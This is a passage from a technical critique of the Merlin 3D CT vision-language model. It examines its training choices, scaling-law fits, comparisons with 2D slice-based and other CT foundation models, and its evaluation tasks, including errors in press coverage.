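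The probes may also have been undertrained. Merlin's zero-shot F1 of 0.741 is well above the 0.641 of a probe trained on all the labels. The developers compare this with the results for CLIP, but in that work a probe trained on all the labels usually beat zero-shot classification with the same encoder. Merlin's probes started from random weights and trained for 10 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is very low for a single new layer. Some models' embeddings contain larger values than others, so too little training could also favour one model over another. A different balance of positives and negatives in the two tests might also explain some of the gap between the zero-shot and probe scores.

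The image-only ResNet processed 150,000 volumes in training (50,000 steps of three volumes each), while Merlin processed about 1.5 million. CT-FM, described in *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography*, did better than the ResNet after training on 148,000 CT scans without labels or text. In a linear-probe test on chest scans, Merlin's developers found that CT-FM and Merlin performed equally well. Merlin had trained on a tenth as many scans, all of the abdomen, so the tie is evidence that text supervision helps. It also shows that a model can learn well from images alone if it has enough of them.

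### Why altering the training images hurt

The developers attributed the harm from image augmentation to altered scans no longer matching their reports. This is plausible given the settings they used. The mild version enlarged or shrank some scans by up to 20%. At 20% enlargement, a normal 12 cm spleen would measure 14.4 cm, but the paired report would still describe it as normal. The strong version allowed changes of up to 40%.

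The changes in brightness were even harsher for CT, where the absolute values have a meaning. The mild version added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The ranges suggest that the program did this after rescaling the scan to run from 0 to 1, in which case 0.1 equals 200 HU, several times the difference in brightness between a liver and a tumour in it. Another setting raised each value to a power between 0.7 and 1.5. At 1.5, water would move from 0 HU to about −290 HU, which is darker than fat.

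Each alteration was applied to only some of the scans. Going by the published probabilities, the mild version left about 64% of scans unchanged and the strong version about 27%. The mild version still did measurable harm, which suggests that these particular alterations were badly suited to CT. Small shifts in position or noise of 10 or 20 HU might do no harm, but the developers don't report trying them. They suggest that a larger dataset might make augmentation more useful.

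### How performance grows with more scans

To estimate the value of more data, the developers trained Merlin on 1%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the training scans and fitted power laws to the scores. For zero-shot classification the result was

F1 = 0.458 × D^0.0524

where D is the number of scans with reports. Doubling D multiplies F1 by 2^0.0524, or 1.037, a gain of 3.7%. Starting from 0.741, twice as many scans would give about 0.77. Ten times as many would give 0.84.

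The table shows the three published fits, with the consequences worked out from them.

| | Fit | Gain from doubling | Fit at 15,331 scans | Measured | Fit reaches 1 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot F1 | 0.458 × D^0.0524 | 3.7% | 0.759 | 0.741 | 3.0 million scans |
| Phenotype AUROC | 0.479 × D^0.0568 | 4.0% | 0.828 | 0.812 | 425,000 scans |
| Phenotype AUPRC | 0.0157 × D^0.239 | 18% | 0.157 | 0.142 | 35 million scans |

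None of these scores can exceed 1, so every fit must fail when extended to enough scans. The AUROC fit fails first, reaching 1 at 425,000 scans. That would mean perfect prediction of hundreds of diagnoses, including some that leave no trace in the abdomen. The usual remedy is to fit the remaining error instead of the score and let the fitted curve level off above zero.

All three fits overestimate the measured score at the full size of the dataset, and for AUROC the overestimate of 0.016 is four times the margin of error. Performance was therefore growing more slowly near the full size than the fitted power laws predict, and forecasts for larger datasets are likely to be too high.

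The developers offer the curves as a guide to how much data a given performance requires. For a target F1 of 0.80, the formula gives about 42,000 scans. Applying the same growth rate to the measured F1 of 0.741 gives about 66,000. If the curve continues to flatten, the true number is higher than either. A hospital could reasonably conclude that it needs several times Merlin's dataset, but these estimates are too uncertain to give a more exact figure.

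The formula is more useful for roughly comparing changes in method with increases in data. By this measure, adding diagnosis codes improves F1 as much as training on about a third more scans, if the difference is real. Starting from ImageNet weights is equivalent to having about three times as many scans, and splitting the reports is equivalent to having about ten times as many. These figures are probably too low, because the real curve is flatter than the fit. A group with a few thousand scans would gain far more from splitting its reports than from any realistic increase in data.

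All five training sets and the test scans came from the same hospital. The curves therefore don't measure the effect of adding scans from other hospitals, which might improve scores less at Stanford and more elsewhere.

### Two models trained on about 400,000 scans

Two abdominal or general CT models published in autumn 2026 were trained on about 26 times as many scans as Merlin. Their results can't be used to extend Merlin's curves because the models also differ from Merlin in almost every other way.

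*RADAR*, the DAMO Academy model, divided its contrast-enhanced abdominal exams into 15 million pairs, about 37 per exam, each consisting of an anatomical structure and the text about it. The model first identifies the organs and then, like fVLM, matches each one to its part of the report.

According to 澎湃新闻, RADAR had an average AUROC of 0.913 for 146 conditions in 18 organs on nearly 40,000 exams from routine care. In a separate test on 300 patients, it did better than 23 of 26 radiologists. With its help, the radiologists' sensitivity, the share of true cases they found, rose by about 10%, and their reading time per case fell by 30.7%. The radiologists saw only the images, not the patient's history or laboratory results, so the test was harder than their normal work.

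RADAR's average AUROC of 0.913 isn't directly comparable with Merlin's 0.812, because RADAR's is for findings of the kind a radiologist reports, while Merlin's is for diagnosis codes, many of which concern conditions that a CT scan shows faintly or not at all. Merlin was also tested on findings, covering 30 conditions with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but those results are F1 scores, which can't be converted into AUROC. The patients, scanners and labelling methods also differ. Even if both models were tested on the same scans, a higher score for RADAR could be due to its organ-level matching as much as to its 400,000 exams.

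The RADAR group also trained a version called RADAR+ from scratch on Merlin's training scans, using automatic outlines of 36 structures and a spacing of 1 × 1 × 5 mm. Because RADAR+ and Merlin were trained on the same exams, any difference between them on the same test scans would come from their methods. Comparing RADAR+ with the original RADAR would be a rougher guide to the value of the additional exams, since the language of the reports and the hospitals also differ.

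The other model is Percival, which Cameron Beeche and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. They trained it on roughly 400,000 scans from about 50,000 patients, according to Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026), an average of eight scans per patient, compared with 1.4 in Merlin's training split. Percival's training set has 26 times as many scans as Merlin's but only about 4.5 times as many patients, and repeated scans of the same person add less variety than scans of new people.

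Percival trained only on scans and reports, by contrastive learning. Penn Medicine describes it as uncovering connections between scans, laboratory values and clinical outcomes, but the preprint, *Generalizable CT Vision-Language Modeling for Population Health and Disease Risk*, explains that the researchers used the other records afterwards, to examine what the model had learned. In more than 20,000 people kept out of training, the embeddings were related to body size, several laboratory measurements and a broad range of diagnoses, some of which doctors don't normally look for on CT. The embeddings also carried information about future risk.

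If an encoder trained on reports already represents much of what the diagnosis codes and blood tests record, adding the codes gives it little new information, which would help explain why they helped little in Merlin's ablations. Percival is only indirect evidence for this, because it was trained on far more reports, and an association across 20,000 people can be real but too weak to be useful for any one of them. Percival's published comparison is with TotalSegmentator, which was designed to outline organs, so it is little guide to how Percival would perform against Merlin, which was built to recognise disease.

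## Experiments comparing whole volumes with slices

To test whether a model needs the whole volume, Merlin's developers used the same scans, codes and reports to train other models that processed each scan as separate slices. In the zero-shot test on Stanford scans, Merlin's average F1 was 0.741. The best model that merged all of a scan's slices reached 0.632, and the best one trained on single slices reached 0.432. Merlin also scored highest on scans from three outside hospitals.

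Merlin's developers attribute its advantage over slice-based models to its 3D encoder, but those models also had weaker training. In later studies by other groups, well-adapted 2D models matched or beat 3D models at classification.

### The argument for volumes

A report and a list of diagnosis codes describe a whole exam, while a slice shows only a thin section of it. In Merlin's grid of 160 levels, a spleen 12 cm long appears in 40 slices, so a random slice misses it three times out of four. An adrenal gland 4 cm tall appears in about 13 slices, or one in every 12. Pairing random slices with text such as "spleen: enlarged" therefore mostly trains the model to match those words with pictures of the pelvis or lungs.

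A program can solve this coverage problem without a 3D encoder by giving the model every slice. The other argument for volumes is that some structures continue from slice to slice. To find a blockage in the bowel, for example, a radiologist follows the bowel through the scan to the point where a swollen loop meets a collapsed one. A 3D network can combine neighbouring slices from its first layer onwards. A slice-based model compresses each slice before comparing it with the next, and may discard details that matter only in combination. The drawback of 3D processing, as *L2GSSL* (2026) notes, is that memory use grows with all three dimensions.

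How much this matters depends on how similar neighbouring slices are. The *Merlin* paper argues that a CT volume differs from a video because anatomy changes rapidly in every direction, whereas successive video frames are much alike. But it also calls the embeddings of a scan's slices "highly-redundant" when it explains how the developers merged them. Both descriptions can be true, because two slices through the middle of the liver, 3 mm apart, look nearly the same, but a small stone may appear in only one.

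### How the developers trained the slice-based models

The developers started from three 2D models. OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP had already learned to match images with text. The third, which they call ResnetCLIP, combined a 2D ResNet152 with the Clinical Longformer text encoder and, like Merlin, started from ImageNet weights. The developers then trained all three on Merlin's phenotypes and split reports, but used one random slice from each scan instead of the whole volume.

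To test the 2D model, the developers ran every slice of a scan through it and averaged the slices' similarities to each phrase. The model therefore received whole scans only during testing.

The 2D-to-3D lifted models also received all 160 slices in training. The image encoder turned each slice into an embedding, and a small added network reduced the 160 embeddings to 64 and then to a single embedding of 512 numbers. As described, this network has separate weights for each slice position. If the top of the liver is at slice 120 in one patient and slice 105 in another, different weights process it, and the network has to learn from examples that the two are equivalent. Merlin avoids this because it applies the same filters at every position and averages the results.

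The table shows the main training settings and the zero-shot results. The lifted models' 10 passes were apparently in addition to the 100 passes on single slices.

| Model | Slices per scan in each pass | Scans per batch | Passes | Zero-shot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 160 | 18 | 100 | 0.741 |
| Lifted OpenCLIP | 160 | 8 | 10 | 0.632 |
| Lifted ResnetCLIP | 160 | 2 | 10 | 0.614 |
| Lifted BiomedCLIP | 160 | 16 | 10 | 0.587 |
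| 2D BiomedCLIP | 1 | 128 | 100 | 0.432 |
| 2D ResnetCLIP | 1 | 128 | 100 | 0.293 |
| 2D OpenCLIP | 1 | 128 | 100 | 0.272 |

### What the zero-shot scores measure

Merlin's lead over the best lifted model is far too large to be due to the choice of test scans, since Merlin's 95% confidence interval is 0.727 to 0.755 and the lifted model's is 0.613 to 0.647. The cause of the lead is less clear.

All six slice-based models scored below the 0.67 that always answering "yes" would earn, and the 2D models scored below the 0.5 expected from a coin flip. Scores that low suggest a strong bias towards answering "no". A program that ignored the scan and answered "yes" at random 19% of the time would score 0.27, the same as 2D OpenCLIP.

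Averaging over slices could bias a model toward phrases that say a finding is absent. If a patient's gallstones are visible in 5 slices, the other 155 fit the phrase "no gallstones" at least as well as "gallstones", and they dominate the average. The developers tried using only the slices that best matched each phrase. For OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP without CT training, using the single best slice raised F1 by about 30%. After training on random slices, however, averaging worked better for all three models, so averaging can't be the whole problem.

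An AUROC for each model would show whether the slice-based models failed to detect the findings or answered "no" too often. Myronenko and colleagues note that Merlin's developers report only yes-or-no decisions for this task. They also found that the list of balanced test cases was not released, so outside groups can't repeat the comparison on the same scans.

The table suggests that covering all slices matters more than using 3D filters. Going from single slices to all slices closed 50% of the gap to Merlin for BiomedCLIP, 72% for ResnetCLIP and 77% for OpenCLIP. The lifted models still encode each slice separately, so 3D filters can explain at most the rest of the gap.

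Merlin's advantage was much larger in retrieval. Given a scan and 1,024 findings sections, it picked the right section more than 30% of the time, while even the best lifted model, BiomedCLIP, was only slightly better than chance. BiomedCLIP had the lowest zero-shot score of the three but the largest batches. Retrieval depends on telling patients apart, and batches of only a few patients provide little training in this.

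### The margins at three outside hospitals

The developers repeated the zero-shot test on abdominal scans from three other hospitals. For each hospital, they compared Merlin with the slice-based model that did best on its scans.

| Test site | Abdominal scans | Best slice-based model | Merlin's lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5,137 | Lifted OpenCLIP | 17.2% |
| Site 1 (another state) | 6,997 | Lifted BiomedCLIP | 34.4% |
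| Site 2 (same state) | 25,986 | Lifted ResnetCLIP | 15.7% |
| Site 3 (same state) | 4,872 | Lifted ResnetCLIP | 8.9% |

Merlin led at every site, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't specific to Stanford's scans. The size of that advantage is much less certain because it varies almost fourfold between sites.

The 34.4% lead at site 1 is the least informative of the three. Merlin's F1 fell by 12.4% there, to about 0.65, which puts the best slice-based model at about 0.48. The *Merlin* paper reports that all the slice-based models did worse than chance at this site, so Merlin's lead over them there doesn't measure the value of 3D processing.

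A 3D encoder should also help least at Site 1, because about 98% of the site's scans have slices thicker than 3 mm and so contain less detail from one slice to the next than Stanford's. Unlike Stanford's radiologists, those at Site 1 describe normal organs in varied wording. This variation could easily have shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" answers, and the slice-based models already leaned heavily towards "no".

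The developers argue that Merlin's lead at site 1 must come from its 3D image encoder, because all the models had the same pretraining and the same text encoder, Clinical Longformer. But their description of the training mentions Clinical Longformer only for ResnetCLIP. If OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP kept their own text encoders, they could not have processed most reports in full. ResnetCLIP is therefore the safest comparison, and it trailed Merlin by 15.7% and 8.9% at the other two sites.

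### Unequal training

The models were trained on the same scans and records, so better data can't explain Merlin's lead. But they differed in several other ways that affect performance.

The 2D models processed far less of each scan than Merlin did. In 100 passes they trained on about 1.5 million slices, while Merlin trained on 1.5 million whole volumes, or about 245 million slices. Even if the program drew a new slice on every pass, a 2D model would have trained on fewer than half of the levels in a typical scan. The developers found that BiomedCLIP's score levelled off after about 30 passes, so training for longer probably wouldn't have helped. Choosing slices in a better way might have helped, for example by drawing only slices that contain the spleen on a spleen step.

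Lifted ResnetCLIP is the closest match to Merlin. Both use the same text encoder and a ResNet152 that started from ImageNet weights. But lifted ResnetCLIP made only 10 passes over whole scans, in batches of two. If 80% of patients have the template text "spleen: normal", both texts in a batch of two would be identical 64% of the time, and the model would learn almost nothing about spleens from those steps. In Merlin's batches of 18, all the texts would be identical less than 2% of the time.

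The developers had to use small batches because a slice-based model must keep intermediate results for all 160 slices in memory while it trains. This is a disadvantage of slice-based models on a single graphics processor, but it doesn't show that separate slices contain too little information, and a group with more processors could avoid it.

Batch size can't explain all the differences in score. BiomedCLIP had batches of 16, almost as large as Merlin's, and still had the lowest zero-shot score of the lifted models. It made only about 9,600 updates in this stage, compared with 85,000 for Merlin, so its training may have stopped too early. The developers report no run in which a lifted model and Merlin had the same batch size and amount of training.

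### Why the gap shrinks after fine-tuning

The developers also compared the encoders on labelled Stanford scans, using linear probes and full fine-tuning. The table shows Merlin's lead as a percentage of the other models' average score, which is the best reading of the published percentages.

| | Linear probe, findings (F1) | Linear probe, phenotypes (AUROC) | Full fine-tuning, findings (F1) | Full fine-tuning, phenotypes (AUROC) |
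|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D models | 54.7% | 59.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| Lifted models | 32.1% | 39.8% | 18.0% | 12.0% |

With frozen encoders, the CT-trained 2D models had F1 scores of about 0.42 on the 30 findings, compared with 0.641 for Merlin. Full fine-tuning raised the 2D models' scores to between 0.556 and 0.576. Merlin's 8.1% lead after fine-tuning implies a score of about 0.61, slightly below its score with a frozen encoder, so the gap narrowed mainly because the 2D models improved.

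Fine-tuning could not have supplied the information needed to recognise these findings if the slices lacked it. The large gap in the linear probe must therefore come mostly from how the encoders represented that information after pretraining. A single layer could easily read out the findings after Merlin's pretraining, but not after training on random slices. The gap is therefore poor evidence that classification requires 3D processing.

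The difference that remains on the 30 findings after fine-tuning may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for 2D OpenCLIP (0.511 to 0.636) includes Merlin's implied score. The lead on phenotypes is less likely to be due to chance, because that score averages hundreds of labels and so varies less.

The linear probe may also have exaggerated the gap. If Merlin's phenotype AUROC in this test was near its usual 0.81, a lead of 59.3% puts the 2D models at about 0.51, barely better than guessing. This is implausibly low for models trained on the same phenotypes, because even one slice shows something about a patient's age, sex and body fat, which help to predict many diagnoses. More likely, the probes were not trained enough to make use of the 2D embeddings.

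After full fine-tuning, the lifted models trailed Merlin by more than the 2D models did, even though they received every slice in training. More coverage shouldn't make a model worse, so the merging network or the way the developers trained it was probably at fault. These lifted models are therefore a weak test of what slice-based processing can do.

### CT Foundation and MedImageInsight

The developers also compared Merlin with two pretrained models. Google's CT Foundation takes a whole CT volume and returns an embedding of 1,408 numbers. Microsoft's MedImageInsight encodes individual images, so the developers passed it each scan as 160 slices and took the median of their embeddings.

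In the linear-probe test, Merlin's lead over CT Foundation was only 5.0% in F1 for findings and 7.7% in AUROC for phenotypes. The 5.0% lead implies an F1 of about 0.61 for CT Foundation, well inside Merlin's confidence interval of 0.574 to 0.701. With small neural networks in place of the single-layer probes, Merlin led by 4.1% on findings and 3.0% on phenotypes. With only a tenth of the labels, the two models performed about equally on findings, but Merlin's lead on phenotypes grew to 14.7%.

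Merlin had an advantage in these tests because it was pretrained on the records that supplied the labels, so the narrow lead is a good result for CT Foundation. Google hasn't released CT Foundation's weights or the details of its training and image processing, and Merlin's developers could use it only by sending their scans to Google's online service, so it is hard to say why the two models performed so similarly.

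MedImageInsight was further behind, by 33.8% on findings and 16.6% on phenotypes. Its training data had included abdominal CT, but the developers used it in a way that probably didn't suit it, so the result may not be clear support for 3D. They converted each slice to a PNG image with the full range of 2,000 Hounsfield units (HU). If the images had the usual 256 grey levels, a tumour 40 HU darker than the liver differed from it by only five levels. They also took the median across slices, which tends to remove anything visible in just a few of them.

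The probes may have been undertrained here too. The *Merlin* paper reports that MedImageInsight's phenotype AUROC rose by 52.5% when the share of labelled scans used increased from 10% to 100%. Calculating back from Merlin's usual 0.81 gives a rise from about 0.46 to 0.70. An AUROC below 0.5 with a tenth of the scans suggests that the probe had learned almost nothing, whatever the embeddings contained.

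### Later studies of pretrained 2D models

Liu, Georgescu and colleagues (2025) at Siemens Healthineers compared 2D and 3D methods on 10 diagnostic tasks in CT and MRI in *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models for Scalable 3D Medical Image Classification*. A frozen MedImageInsight encoder with a learned way of combining slices had an average AUROC of 0.785. Adapting MedImageInsight with their full method, AnyMC3D, raised the average to 0.894. The best 3D network, which had no pretraining, reached 0.833.

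AnyMC3D makes two changes to the usual slice-by-slice approach. The first is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights W fixed and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

B and A are narrow matrices whose shared dimension r is 8, and α scales the correction. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, which has about a million weights, the correction has only 16,384. The encoder can therefore adjust to a new task without retraining all of its weights.

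The second change is in how the slices are combined. If h_s is the embedding of slice s, d is its length and q is a learned query for the task, the weight of each slice and the embedding v of the whole scan are

a_s = exp(h_s · q / √d) / Σ_t exp(h_t · q / √d)

v = Σ_s a_s h_s

If one slice out of 160 shows a small tumour, an ordinary average gives it a weight of 1/160, or 0.6%. If its value of h_s · q / √d is 6 higher than that of every other slice, this formula gives it a weight of 403 / (403 + 159), or 72%. The formula ignores the order of the slices, yet it worked better than methods that process them in sequence. For these tasks, finding the right slices seems to have mattered more than following structures from one slice to the next.

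The result holds for the five abdominal tasks, which cover pancreatic cancer and injuries to the bowel, liver, kidneys and spleen. AnyMC3D averaged 0.955 on them with DINOv3, an encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, compared with 0.912 for the best 3D network.

Liu and colleagues did not test Merlin. Their two pretrained 3D models had not learned from radiology reports, and both did worse on average than the best 3D network without pretraining. The study is strong evidence that frozen encoders understate what 2D models can do, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a good 2D model would beat Merlin. It also casts doubt on earlier benchmarks such as *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025), which averaged frozen slice embeddings from over 40,000 chest CT volumes. Liu and colleagues report that their method raised AUROC by 0.11 over this approach with the same encoder.

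In *Raptor*, An, Jeong and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles compared Merlin with a method that uses DINOv2, a frozen 2D encoder pretrained on photographs. The method cuts each volume into slices in three directions, averages the encoder's output over the slices in each direction, and shrinks the result by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. This last step roughly preserves the distances between scans and needs no training. A simple classifier using the resulting embeddings beat a fine-tuned Merlin by an average of 9% over nine classification datasets.

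The datasets were a poor match for Merlin, since they included brain MRI, chest CT and electron-microscope images of synapses. The paper also wrongly lists Merlin as a chest model. On all six datasets from the 3D MedMNIST benchmark, a 3D ResNet trained from scratch also beat Merlin. The ResNet's average AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.907 for Raptor and 0.836 for Merlin. Merlin's pretraining didn't transfer well to such different images. Most of its deficit on those six datasets can't be due to its 3D design, because the ResNet is 3D too.

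An and colleagues also showed a weakness of averaging over slices. They inserted handwritten digits of various sizes into volumes and tested whether a classifier could detect them. AUROC was 0.988 for digits 64 pixels wide, 0.758 at 32 pixels and 0.520, about the same as guessing, at 16 pixels. Raptor normally uses volumes 256 pixels wide, so in a scan covering 384 mm, 16 pixels would be 24 mm. Tumours look different from handwritten digits, but a method that misses objects of this size would be risky for finding small lesions. Merlin also averages over the whole volume before classifying it, but the features it averages have been trained for the task.

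*Multimodal, Multi-Disease Medical Imaging Foundation Model (MerMED-FM)* (2025) also reports a better result than Merlin's for lung cancer, with an AUROC of 0.974 against 0.940. Merlin was unlikely to score higher on this test, which used single CT slices, because it was built for abdominal volumes. Its 0.940 is therefore surprisingly good.

Two studies compare design choices within a single system. *OmniCT* (2026) describes a language model for CT that worked better with 2D encoders than with 3D ones across tasks and organs, although its developers don't claim that 2D features can fully represent a volume. *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026) reports that, for CT exams of the small bowel, showing each slice at several contrast settings helped more than adding views from other directions, which made classification worse.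 In An and colleagues' tests, by contrast, using all three directions raised average AUROC from 0.887 to 0.901. The value of extra spatial coverage evidently depends on the task and on how a model combines the views.

Slice-based encoders can also help select training data. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026), researchers used different measures of similarity to reference examples to choose 30% of a pool of 35,000 scans, then trained the same kind of model on each selection. Choosing with a 2D measure gave an F1 of 0.742, compared with at most 0.699 with the 3D model CT-FM.

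### The case for 3D models

Supporters of 3D models can reply that most of these studies compare strong 2D pretraining with weak 3D pretraining. DINOv2 was trained on more than a hundred million photographs, while the largest 3D model in An and colleagues' comparison was trained on 160,000 CT volumes. On this view, 2D models win because they were trained on more data, and their advantage should fade as 3D datasets grow.

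The best evidence for this comes from *nnFoundation* (2026), a study from the German Cancer Research Center and its partners. Harsy, Wald and colleagues pretrained two 3D models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET volumes and compared them with earlier models, including Merlin and Curia. Curia, the slice-based encoder that did best in Suprijadi and colleagues' resolution tests, is a strong 2D model for comparison. It was trained on 150,000 imaging exams, according to *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026).

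Across eight classification datasets, the 3D transformer version of nnFoundation had an average AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.739 for Curia, a 2D model. CT-FM, with far less pretraining than nnFoundation, scored 0.749. The nnFoundation transformer had the best average rank, but its lead over Curia and CT-FM was within the margin of error. In writing chest CT reports, the nnFoundation transformer had an F1 of 43.7, compared with Curia's 42.8. Harsy and colleagues' results show that large-scale pretraining has brought 3D models level with a good 2D model at classification, but not clearly ahead of it.

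3D models have a clearer advantage in segmentation, which means outlining organs and tumours. The convolutional version of nnFoundation had the best average over 34 segmentation datasets. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that 3D networks dominate segmentation contests, but 2D methods or close variants won every 3D classification contest they reviewed from the previous five years. They suggest that a classifier can combine evidence from separate slices, while an accurate outline depends on exactly how neighbouring slices relate. If they are right, Merlin's 3D encoder is most useful for tasks other than the classification tests its developers used to compare it with slices.

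Some designs fall between whole-volume and slice-based models. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that adapting 2D encoders is attractive when data are limited but works best with an explicit mechanism for keeping neighbouring slices consistent. In *DALE-CT* (2026), a chest CT example, the slice encoder was trained with information about depth, and its embeddings could be used to put shuffled slices back in order. The embeddings from a version that treated every slice independently still encoded each slice's height in the body but otherwise lacked this structure.

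The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) finds no basis for a general ranking of 2D and 3D approaches, because studies change the architecture, data, supervision and tests all at once. It explicitly excludes Merlin as evidence that 3D pretraining is better. That is fair for classification, because Merlin's developers kept the data and supervision the same, which is more than most studies do, but varied the batch sizes and the length of training.

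A better test would be to train an adapted 2D encoder with learned slice weights on Merlin's scans and reports, using the same batch size and number of passes as Merlin. *CT-IDP* did part of this by training DINOv3 on Merlin's dataset, combining each slice with the ones directly above and below it. It took a plain average over the scan instead of learning slice weights, and used the model as a baseline for a method based on organ measurements, not as an alternative to Merlin.

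## The authors' tests on new tasks, hospitals and body regions

Merlin's developers report results on 752 tasks, but 692 of them are phenotypes, the same kind of label the model learned to predict in training. The other 60 are more varied, and on Stanford's patients Merlin did well on most of them but was clearly weak at writing reports. At a hospital in another state, its average F1 score for 30 findings fell from 0.741 to 0.647.

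### What the 752 tasks are

NIH's press release mentions "more than 750 individual tasks", and Yee, in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*, repeats the exact figure for the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The total breaks down as follows:

| Type of task | Tasks | Source of the correct answers | Further training of Merlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotypes | 692 | Diagnosis codes from the same visit | None |
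| Zero-shot findings | 31 | Reports (30), fracture grades (1) | None |
| Matching scans to reports | 2 | The scan's own report | None |
| Disease within five years | 6 | Later diagnosis codes | Yes |
| Writing reports | 1 | Radiologists' reports | Yes, with a language model |
| Outlining organs | 20 | Outlines in a public dataset | Yes |

Phenotypes make up 92% of the tasks, and many of them overlap. Type 2 diabetes and diabetes mellitus are separate tasks, although everyone positive for the first is also positive for the second. The 20 structures counted as organs include seven vertebrae and the sacrum.

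A high score doesn't show whether Merlin benefited from using whole CT volumes or from training on hospital records. The five-year disease prediction and organ-outlining tests include a 3D network of the same design without Merlin's pretraining, so they help show the effect of supervision from the records. At the outside hospitals, the developers compared Merlin with slice-based models trained on the same records, which helps show the effect of using volumes, although the training was unequal. The main comparison models in retrieval and report writing had never trained on Stanford's data, so those tests can't separate the two effects.

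### Predicting diagnosis codes

Merlin's mean AUROC of 0.812 covers only phenotypes with more than 20 positive test scans. It varies little with how common the diagnosis is, at 0.804 for the most common quarter and 0.808 for the rarest.

A model with an AUROC at this level would still produce many false alarms. If the scores of patients with and without a diagnosis follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that catches 80% of the patients with the diagnosis also flags about 34% of those without it. At the average prevalence of 3.1%, 31 of every 1,000 patients have the diagnosis. The model would flag 25 of them and about 330 of the others, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

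NIH wrote that performance "rose to 90%" for a subset of 102 codes. Those phenotypes were selected after the test because they scored above 0.9. The *Merlin* paper counts 102 of them in the main text but 93 in a supplementary table.

The developers compared Merlin with other encoders that they had trained on the same codes, but not with a model given only each patient's age and sex. Those two facts predict many diagnoses, and a CT scan reveals both, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.812 reflects signs of disease.

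To examine which image features Merlin uses, the developers applied a method called Latent Shift to two phenotypes. It relies on a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses a scan into a short list of numbers z and rebuilds the scan from them. If D(z) is the rebuilt scan and f is Merlin's estimate for a phenotype, the program calculates

z′ = z − λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z

and rebuilds the scan from z′. The derivative gives the direction in which the estimate rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the estimate, and λ sets the size of the step. Changing z instead of individual voxels helps to keep the altered scan realistic. As described earlier, the fluid around a lung receded in one altered scan and an enlarged spleen shrank in the other.

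The check can only reveal Merlin's reliance on features that the autoencoder can reproduce. If Merlin relied on a thin catheter that the autoencoder blurred away, the altered scan wouldn't show that reliance.

### Matching scans to reports

For the retrieval test, the developers divided the test set into pools and ranked all the reports in a pool by similarity to each scan. The table gives the share of scans for which the right report ranked first or in the top eight.

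| Pool size | Findings, first | Findings, top eight | Impressions, first | Impressions, top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78.0% | 98.9% | 35.2% | 79.6% |
| 64 | 69.6% | 96.8% | 25.3% | 66.3% |
| 128 | 60.8% | 92.7% | 17.4% | 53.2% |

Random guessing among 64 texts picks the right one 1.6% of the time. The developers included impressions sections in the test because they worried that Merlin might match the long findings sections by some shortcut. Merlin had never trained on impressions sections, so its score of 25.3% on them is good evidence that it matches medical content.

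The much higher score for findings is probably partly due to Stanford's template. A findings section usually has an entry for either the prostate or the uterus, so a model that recognises the patient's sex can rule out about half the pool. This is a valid use of the image, but it doesn't involve recognising disease.

Retrieval was much worse on 7,000 scans from an outside hospital. The developers report only that Merlin did five to seven times as well as OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP there. At Stanford, those two models scored 1.6% and 2.1% when choosing among 64 findings sections. If they were equally close to chance at the outside hospital, Merlin picked the right report roughly 8% to 15% of the time. Differences in reporting style directly affect this test because it uses the outside hospital's reports.

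The developers suggest that radiologists could use retrieval to find earlier patients with similar scans. Their test doesn't measure this well, because it counts only the patient's own report as correct, even when another patient's report describes the scan equally well.

### Predicting disease within five years

For each of six chronic diseases, the developers selected patients who had not been diagnosed with it by the time of the scan. They labeled patients positive if they were diagnosed within the next five years and negative if their records covered those five years without a diagnosis. They excluded patients whose records ended sooner without a diagnosis. NIH called the selected patients "healthy", but the only disease they had to be free of was the one in question, and they had just had a hospital CT scan.

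The developers fine-tuned Merlin and an identical network that started from ImageNet weights on scans that were not in Merlin's pretraining data. The table gives the AUROCs when all the available labels were used.

| Disease | Positive / negative training scans | Merlin | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 / 513 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Diabetes | 80 / 474 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
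| Hypertension | 111 / 404 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 69 / 518 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 136 / 504 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Osteoporosis | 68 / 527 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average | | 0.757 | 0.71 |

NIH's press release says that Merlin identified the patient at higher risk "75% of the time, versus 68% for the other model". This comparison is wrong. With all the labels, Merlin scored 0.757 and the other model 0.71, a lead of about five points. With a tenth of the labels, Merlin scored 0.708 and the other model 0.68, a lead of about three points. The 68% may come from this second comparison, or from subtracting seven points from 75 because the developers said that Merlin did 7% better. Their 7% is a relative difference (0.757 is about 7% more than 0.71).

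Even the five-point lead is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The developers used 60% of this data for training and 20% for testing, so the test split should contain only about 23 people who developed osteoporosis. With so few cases, a standard formula for AUROC error gives a margin of about ±0.11, but the *Merlin* paper reports ±0.04. For the six-disease average, the margin should be at least ±0.04 instead of the published ±0.015. Either the test set was larger than the stated split implies or the intervals are too narrow.

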